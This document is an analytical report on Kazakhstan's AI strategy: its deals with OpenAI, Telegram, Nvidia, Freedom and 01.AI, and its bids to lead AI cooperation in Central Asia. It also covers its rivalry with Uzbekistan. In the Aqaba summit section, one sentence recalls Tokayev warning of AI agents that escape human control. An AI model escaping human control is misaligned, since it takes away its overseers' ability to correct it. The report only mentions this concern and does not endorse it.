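ChatGPT Edu is supposed to produce teaching materials in Kazakh, Russian and English. Kazakh is the critical case because much less Kazakh text exists for training a model. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, named Kazakh and Azerbaijani as the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT, according to Басенова (2026), in *Казахский язык вошел в число самых быстрорастущих в ChatGPT*. This growth is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes errors in a Kazakh grammar exercise or a history lesson, and a teacher who has to correct every worksheet saves little time. An independent test of accuracy by subject and school year would cost little compared with the rollout.

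The public terms on data protection are general. Astana Hub promises institutions a "dedicated secure workspace" and compliance with Kazakh law on information security and personal data. Parents and teachers would want to know where OpenAI stores the conversations, how long it keeps them, and whether administrators at a school, a ministry or Bilim Group can read them. Administrators' access matters because the state employs most teachers in Kazakhstan. Teachers may also paste pupils' work or marks into the system, so the terms affect children who have no account.

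Freedom's commitment runs for three years, to about the end of 2028. The published summary of the memorandum does not cover what happens afterwards. The government could then pay, find another sponsor, negotiate a smaller contract or move teachers to a different product. By then, many teachers will have built lessons and custom assistants inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI will have more power to set the price. Kazakhstan could reduce this risk now by asking for a way to export teachers' work and by budgeting for a renewal before the free period ends.

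### Telegram's laboratory and computing network

The agreement with Telegram, the messaging service, is much vaguer. Its co-founder Pavel Durov announced at the opening of Alem.ai on 2 October 2025 that Telegram was launching an AI laboratory there. The first project would link Telegram with the national supercomputer cluster, which Durov hoped would become "the first major provider of computing power" for a new network, as quoted in The Times of Central Asia's *Pavel Durov’s Telegram Launches AI Laboratory at Alem.ai in Astana* (2025).

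The network is meant to combine blockchain and decentralised computing to give more than a billion users private access to AI, according to Volkov's *Pavel Durov Announces Launch of AI Lab in Kazakhstan*, a report for the Kazakh news site Orda. With an ordinary chatbot, a user's question goes to a data centre controlled by one company, which can usually read it. In a decentralised network, many owners of AI chips rent out their machines. The app encrypts the question, and the network sends it to a machine with spare capacity. That machine decrypts the question and runs the model inside a sealed part of the hardware, which the owner is not supposed to be able to inspect, then sends back an encrypted answer. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls, records the work and pays the owner in cryptocurrency. Telegram's Cocoon network, which began handling requests at the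 end of November 2025, follows this design.

The privacy of such a system depends heavily on the sealed hardware. Security researchers have broken this kind of protection when they had physical access to the machine, which the operator of a supercomputer also has. If Kazakhstan became a main supplier, Telegram's users would rely on the chipmaker's engineering to keep their questions from a government. The risk may be small for any one user, but the product's selling point is that nobody has to trust the operator.

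In return for computing power, Kazakhstan would get a well-known tenant for Alem.ai and perhaps a paying customer for its machines. Durov's announcement gave no price, amount of computing power or term, and was worded as a "hope" rather than a contractual commitment. Any capacity that serves Telegram's users would be unavailable to the universities and start-ups for which the government says it bought the machines.

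Tokayev's press service immediately reported that Telegram had "launched AI laboratories" at Alem.ai. The same day, deputy minister Rostislav Konyashkin more cautiously called the event a "technical opening", with companies due to move in gradually. He expected the Telegram laboratory to start work with the rest of the centre by the end of 2025, according to TASS's *Telegram’s AI laboratory in Kazakhstan to go live this year*. It is unclear whether the laboratory now does regular research, or whether any Kazakh machine has ever processed a request for Telegram's network.

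### Nvidia, Firebird and the data center valley

Kazakhstan's hardware plans are far larger than either of these agreements, and most of them depend on Nvidia's chips. Omirgazy (2026) reports in *Tokayev Discusses Major AI and Data Center Projects with Global Technology Leaders* that Kazakhstan already has two supercomputer clusters built on Nvidia technology. The bigger projects are at various stages between informal agreement and construction.

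Freedom is also the sponsor of a planned "Sovereign AI Hub" on Nvidia hardware, which it announced with the AI ministry in November 2025. Freedom would operate the hub. gov.kz's *Collaborative Effort to Advance Central Asia’s AI Infrastructure* puts the expected cost at $2 billion and the site's available power at 100 megawatts, and says that Freedom "intends" to be the main financier. Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Freedom Holding Corp (FRHC) Reports 2026 Earnings* calls the document it signed with the ministry and Nvidia a "non-binding memorandum of understanding". In February Turlov said that work on the feasibility study and financial model was still under way. The company's *Annual Report 2026* lists raising the money and obtaining advanced chips among the project's risks.

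Later in 2026 Freedom and the ministry signed a further memorandum, with the American bank Citi, to explore ways of financing a large AI cluster. The announcement, gov.kz's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster*, gives no sum or capacity, and it is unclear whether the cluster is the November project or a second one. Either way, one private group now backs both the teachers' licences and a flagship data centre, so a bad year for Freedom could hurt two of Kazakhstan's best-known American partnerships.

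The "data center valley" is a planned site at Ekibastuz, a coal and power town in Pavlodar Region in the north-east. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov told parliament in June 2026 that a 125-megawatt data centre would open there in the first half of 2027 and an identical one in 2028. Each would have about 20 times the capacity of the 6-megawatt centre in Astana that currently holds all government data. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Data Center Valley Attracts Firebird and NVIDIA Partnership* (2026) reports that 300 megawatts of power are already available at the site, with expansion to 1 gigawatt planned. These figures show how much computing the site's electricity supply could support, but not how many chips anyone has ordered.

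Bektenov also said that Firebird, an American cloud and infrastructure company with Nvidia as its main partner, had agreed to take part. He spoke of a "$10 billion investment from Firebird alone". The newspaper reported instead that Firebird plans to participate in a project valued at about $10 billion, which could mean providing only part of the money or raising it from others later. Neither version establishes that Firebird has signed a binding contract or secured the chips, which would also need American export approval.

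The American investment firm General Atlantic has also expressed interest in the valley, and Tokayev has discussed a possible role for G42. Elsewhere in the country, Singapore's GK Hyperscale is building two data centres, in the Akmola and Karaganda regions. China's SuperX AI Technology is considering a 1-gigawatt cluster, which would be the hardest of all these projects to reconcile with the Pax Silica declaration.

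Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first visited Astana on 23 October 2026, giving the programme its best publicity so far. At Alem.ai he told Madiyev that Kazakhstan could do more than export energy and could "transform the energy into intelligence and export intelligence". *NVIDIA CEO Sees Kazakhstan as Emerging AI Hub During First Visit* (Satubaldina, 2026) also quotes him advising the country to develop its own language models as a matter of national security. Huang has an interest in this, since every country that wants "sovereign AI" has to buy chips to run it. His point about energy is still reasonable, because Ekibastuz has coal, power stations and room to build. But foreign customers that have promised to cut emissions may not want computing that runs on coal.

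### 01.AI and the national language model

Kazakhstan worked on AlemLLM with 01.AI, a Beijing company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. When Tokayev spoke to university partners on 19 November 2026, he credited domestic scientists with developing key components of AlemLLM and of an earlier model, KazLLM, and did not dwell on the Chinese partnership. Both accounts can be true, because developers of national models often take an existing foreign model and train it further on local text. It is unclear how the partners divided the work, what Kazakhstan paid, and whether its own engineers could produce the next version alone.

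Kazakhstan's dependence on 01.AI is milder than its dependence on OpenAI. If Kazakhstan holds the finished model and runs it on its own supercomputers, 01.AI cannot switch it off. ChatGPT Edu runs on OpenAI's systems, so access ends with the contract. But a national model will quickly become outdated, and teachers or officials will not use it out of patriotism if a foreign one writes better Kazakh.

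### Markets for American technology

Madiyev made the government's case for these partnerships to an American audience in his Newsweek article, nine days before the G20 summit in Miami. He argued that the long-term value of American AI exports depends on what other economies can build with them. Kazakh developers know the country's industries, languages and customers. When they adapt American technology to a mine, a farm or a power station, their applications continually need computing, software and services, which American companies can sell. He conceded that Kazakh and American firms would sometimes compete but expected the market to grow for both.

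His main example is Higgsfield AI, a video-generation company with investors including Nvidia and much of its engineering staff in Kazakhstan. The company reports more than 40 million registered users, and its largest market is the United States. He also cites exports of IT services, which rose from $33.5 million in 2020 to more than $1.1 billion in 2025. Those figures cover the whole IT sector, and most of the period came before the agreements with OpenAI and Nvidia, so the growth is not evidence that the agreements work.

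The objection is that Kazakhstan owns very little of what these projects run on. The chips come from Nvidia, the teachers' assistant from OpenAI, and the money from Freedom or from foreign investors who have mostly not committed it yet. Higgsfield has its headquarters in San Francisco. Bektenov justified the data center valley by saying that Kazakhstan needed its own infrastructure instead of foreign platforms, but he was also announcing that an American company would be its leading investor. Madiyev offers American firms recurring demand, which means Kazakhstan would have to keep paying them.

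In *Kazakhstan's AI Strategy* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026), Madiyev describes a plan that starts with energy and computing infrastructure, then moves to chips, cloud services and language models. Hardly any country makes its own advanced chips, and a business can profit from imported machines if it owns the product it makes with them. Kazakhstan already controls its energy supply and has a realistic chance of succeeding in applications. Tokayev said in November that students had developed more than 22,000 AI projects and that businesses, hospitals, energy companies and farms were using hundreds of them. No independent count confirms these official figures. If even a modest share of the projects became companies with paying customers, they would strengthen Madiyev's argument more than another memorandum with Nvidia would.

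## The bid to lead AI cooperation in Central Asia

Tokayev also wants Kazakhstan's neighbours to use what it is building. Central Asia consists of five former Soviet republics: Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. Kazakhstan has the largest economy, but Uzbekistan has almost twice as many people. If Kazakhstan led the region in AI, its neighbours' officials would come to regional offices in Astana, their universities would rent time on Kazakh supercomputers, their lawmakers would borrow from Kazakhstan's AI law, and their engineers would train at Alem.ai. Most of Tokayev's proposals so far concern offices, summits and joint texts, which cost less to offer than computing power and are easier for neighbours to accept.

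### The offer to host WAICO's regional office

In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Tokayev asked for Kazakhstan to host WAICO's first meeting and added, in Akorda's English text, "We also propose to harbour its Regional Office for Central Asia." Bland reports that Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had also signed the founding agreement, but Turkmenistan had not. Turkmenistan probably stayed out because it has a policy of permanent neutrality and joins few organisations. For now, an office in Kazakhstan would serve at most four of the five Central Asian states.

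Tokayev also asked WAICO to create an international network of AI schools and centres of excellence, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2026). If the office ran the regional part of that network, it could bring students and foreign teachers to Kazakhstan and give Kazakh officials a say in what the students learn. Without such a programme, the office would do little more than liaison work.

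WAICO decides who hosts the office, and it is unclear whether it has chosen anyone. Kazakhstan is a strong candidate because it is a founding member and asked early. But the office could irritate Washington more than membership does. Kazakhstan can present signing up to WAICO's general aims as harmless, but a permanent branch of a Chinese-led body in Astana would be harder to explain to the American officials who drafted the letter on choosing sides. Limiting the office to training would reduce that problem.

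Tokayev described another office as already settled, the Asia-Pacific Digital Solutions Centre for Sustainable Development, which Almaty will host under the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP). It covers digital technology in general and serves a region far larger than Central Asia, so it would not make Kazakhstan the centre of Central Asia's AI policy. But it does give Kazakhstan a UN institution that neither superpower has much reason to oppose.

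### The partnership proposal of October 2026

Tokayev presented his main regional plan to Kazakhstan's neighbours on 8 October 2026 at the Consultative Meeting in Avaza, a Turkmen resort. The meeting is the regular summit of the Central Asian presidents, and Azerbaijan's president now also attends. The Astana Times' *Tokayev Calls for Stronger Regional Cooperation at Central Asia-Azerbaijan Summit* (2026) reports that he proposed a Central Asian AI partnership programme and a declaration on the responsible use of AI.

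He was more tentative than the headlines, suggesting that the presidents "consider the possibility" of preparing a programme for research centres, universities and technology companies to exchange information and experience. He called the safe use of AI an essential condition and said the countries should start working out common ways to control its risks. The passage, quoted by the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az in *Казахстан предложил странам Центральной Азии и Азербайджану совместно разработать декларацию по ИИ* (2026), contains no budget, secretariat or deadline. Elsewhere in the speech he was more specific, with a target of $20 billion for trade within the region and a youth forum in 2027.

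According to Astana TV, he introduced the idea by listing what Kazakhstan already had: an AI law, a digital strategy, supercomputer clusters and Alem.ai. The list implies that Kazakhstan would be the senior partner, but in the remarks the channel quoted, he did not offer the neighbours time on the clusters. A set number of computing hours for Kyrgyz or Tajik universities would have given the neighbours a reason to join that an exchange of experience does not provide.

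Tokayev had already proposed the declaration at the previous Consultative Meeting, in Tashkent on 16 November 2025 (Aliyev, 2025, *Kazakhstan calls for Central Asian countries to develop AI usage declaration*). Euronews (2025) listed documents from that meeting, including a regional security concept and a catalogue of security risks, but no AI declaration. Almost eleven months later, he was still asking his colleagues to start drafting it.

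Judging by published summaries of the joint statement, the presidents adopted neither proposal at Avaza. AI appears once in the detailed summary by 1news.az, in a list of fields where the countries will exchange good practice. Vesti.az, another Azerbaijani outlet, gives the same account. Diplomats usually settle such statements before the presidents speak, so the omission of the partnership programme is not a rejection. The declaration's omission is more significant, because the governments had known about that proposal since the previous November. The presidents did welcome a centre that the UN's ITU had set up in Azerbaijan, outside Central Asia, to support digital start-ups, giving it the kind of collective endorsement that Tokayev wanted for his proposals.

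*Turkmanistondagi Maslahat uchrashuvi* (2026), a round-up of the presidents' initiatives by Uzbekistan's state news agency, UZA, begins its entry on Tokayev with the trade target and leaves out AI. This suggests that the proposal did not make a strong impression in Tashkent, but the evidence is weak because a short digest has to omit something.

Tokayev told the Consultative Meeting that its members had put forward more than 200 initiatives since 2018 and carried out only a small proportion, and he asked the foreign ministries to work out which were still worth pursuing. The Eurasian Economic Union took less than six months to adopt the AI statement he had suggested there. It has a permanent commission whose staff can draft and circulate a text, while the Consultative Meeting has no comparable bureaucracy, so a proposal there can easily wait from one summit to the next unless a government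 assigns people to it. Azerbaijan chairs the meeting in 2027 and will have more influence than Kazakhstan over whether the declaration reaches the agenda.

Tokayev has also made similar offers to other groups of countries. At an informal summit of the Organization of Turkic States on 15 May 2026, he argued that its members had to work together to avoid "remaining on the sidelines of progress" and proposed a shared AI network, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Proposes Turkic AI Network and Digital Integration at Turkic States Summit*. At an earlier summit with the European Union in Uzbekistan, he proposed a joint innovation campus at Astana Hub, according to the hub. The Astana Times' *C5+1 SI Conference Highlights AI Cooperation and Digital Growth in Central Asia* reported on an AI conference that Astana hosted in late September 2026 for the C5+1, the format in which the United States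 meets the five Central Asian states.

These schemes would often involve the same people. A university in Bishkek could belong to the Turkic network, the Central Asian programme and the WAICO schools, each with its own meetings. Proposing several schemes improves the chance that one gets funded, but it also spreads the region's few qualified officials and researchers across more projects. The Turkic network has the clearest technical purpose. Kazakh and Kyrgyz are closely related, and Uzbek is a more distant relative, so pooling text and speech recordings could improve language models for all three. Tajik, however, is a form of Persian, and Tajikistan is not a member of the Turkic organisation.

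### The Aqaba Process summit in Astana

On 6 November 2026, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan co-chaired a summit on AI security in Astana. It was the first Central Asian meeting of the Aqaba Process, which the king started in 2015 to coordinate action against terrorism and violent extremism. The presidents of Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan attended. Kyrgyzstan sent its foreign minister and Azerbaijan sent the speaker of its parliament, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Hosts Aqaba Process Summit on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

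The agenda was narrower than "AI security" suggests. News Central Asia's *Саммит Акабского процесса в Астане* (2026) says it covered how terrorists and extremists use AI for propaganda, recruitment, deepfakes and fundraising, and how governments can use AI in defence. Three weeks earlier at CICA, Tokayev had warned of AI agents that escape human control, a different problem that needs different experts.

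The site noted that very little information was available about the proceedings, which is normal for the Aqaba Process. The process brings together heads of state and intelligence and defence chiefs, has no permanent membership and takes no binding decisions. News Central Asia found no joint declaration or communiqué in the media it reviewed. The Astana Times' report that day listed the participants and described the forum's purpose but mentioned no proposal by Tokayev. Confidential talks may have produced useful contacts between security services, but outsiders cannot confirm this or credit Kazakhstan for it.

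The one concrete proposal that News Central Asia identified came from Uzbekistan, whose president, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, offered to host a Central Asian office of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. He also proposed a Tashkent programme called "Enlightenment against ignorance in the digital age". Kazakhstan had a modest diplomatic success in providing the venue and bringing three neighbouring presidents to a discussion of AI, but Mirziyoyev used the occasion to bid for a permanent institution for Uzbekistan.

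The summit also did not create a lasting role for Astana, because the forum moves between hosts. Earlier rounds in 2026 covered drones, at Sandhurst in Britain, and recruitment through online games, in New York. Australia has offered to host a meeting in 2027 on online extremism and the misuse of new technologies.

### Uzbekistan as a rival

Uzbekistan is the only neighbour large enough to compete with Kazakhstan in every area. Its AI strategy, adopted in October 2024, runs to 2030 and aims for $1.5 billion in AI-based software and services. President Mirziyoyev has offered long tax exemptions to foreign companies that invest heavily in AI and data centres in Karakalpakstan, in the west of the country. The Saudi company DataVolt has agreed to develop data centres in Uzbekistan. Both governments are trying to attract the same kind of investor with similar offers of land, power and special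 legal treatment.

Kazakhstan leads Central Asia in the most widely cited ranking, the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The Times of Central Asia reports that it came 60th of 195 countries in the 2025 edition. In 2024 it was 76th, behind Uzbekistan in 70th. The index assesses how well prepared a government is to use AI, so a new ministry, law and strategy can raise a country's position before any of them has had much effect. The newspaper also says that Kazakhstan's progress has been strongest in state-run digital services, and weaker in private AI companies that can compete abroad.

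Kazakhstan has an advantage in computing because it already has two supercomputer clusters. The larger data centres planned in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are a poor basis for comparison, because investors can drop or shrink them before any chips arrive. IT exports are also hard to compare. Madiyev gives a figure of more than $1.1 billion for Kazakhstan in 2025, while Uzbekistan is aiming for $5 billion by 2030. It is unclear how much Uzbekistan was exporting by 2025, or whether the two governments count exports in the same way.

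Uzbekistan plans to train far more people than Kazakhstan. Its "Five Million AI Leaders" programme aims to reach five million people by 2030, mostly pupils and students. Kazakhstan has a programme to train 100,000 IT specialists, besides the ChatGPT licences for its teachers. The two programmes are hardly comparable, since Uzbekistan's offers a short online course and Kazakhstan's a professional qualification, but the Uzbek programme makes it unlikely that Uzbekistan will depend on Kazakhstan for basic AI skills. Kazakhstan would have a better chance of attracting Uzbeks to advanced courses or laboratories at Alem.ai.

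Kazakhstan has joined Washington's Pax Silica initiative, while Uzbekistan has not. If membership makes American technology easier to obtain, Kazakhstan could become a supplier to its neighbours. If Washington instead uses membership to impose conditions, Uzbekistan may have more freedom to buy from both sides.

### Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan

Tajikistan has fewer resources than either of them, but it moved early. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2022, and in July 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Tajik-sponsored resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia. Tajikistan also plans a regional AI centre in Dushanbe. The resolution does not oblige countries to act or pay, and it is unclear whether the centre has the money and staff to operate. Even so, Tajikistan already has an international text on AI in the region, while Tokayev is still seeking one from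 the Consultative Meeting.

The Dushanbe centre may also compete with the WAICO office in Kazakhstan for trainers and donors. The two governments could divide the work, with teaching in Dushanbe and computing in Kazakhstan. Tajikistan has plenty of hydropower in summer but regularly rations electricity in winter, which makes it difficult to run large data centres there all year.

Kyrgyzstan is the neighbour most closely tied to Kazakhstan's AI diplomacy. As a member of the Eurasian Economic Union, it has already adopted one AI text that Tokayev suggested. Its AI rules developed separately, in a Digital Code that President Sadyr Japarov signed in the summer of 2025, a few months before Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law. At Avaza, Japarov proposed a single e-commerce platform for the region. That would be more immediately useful to small exporters than a declaration on AI, and Kazakhstan could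 support it as part of the same programme.

Turkmenistan is the Central Asian country least likely to follow another's lead on AI. It tightly controls internet access and has stayed out of WAICO. But President Serdar Berdimuhamedov hosted the October meeting and attended the Aqaba summit, so he is willing to discuss AI in forums that impose no obligations.

### What would persuade the neighbours

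Kazakhstan's Central Asian neighbours have accepted it as a host more readily than as a leader. They attend its summits, and three of them also joined WAICO, but China proposed that organisation and they had their own reasons to sign. None is known to have modelled its AI law on Kazakhstan's. The Alem.cloud supercomputer could be Kazakhstan's best argument for leading the region, since Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan would struggle to justify the cost of a comparable machine, but it is unclear whether any institution in a neighbouring country uses it.

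Selling computing power across borders would raise problems that signing a declaration does not. A neighbour's health ministry would need to know who could read its records and whether Kazakh authorities could demand them. The operator would also have to comply with any American restrictions on who may use its chips. Research that uses no personal data would be a safer start. Glaciers in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan feed rivers that all five countries use, and scientists could train models on shared measurements to forecast floods and water shortages. Kazakhstan could offer computing time for this work before its neighbours agree on a declaration.
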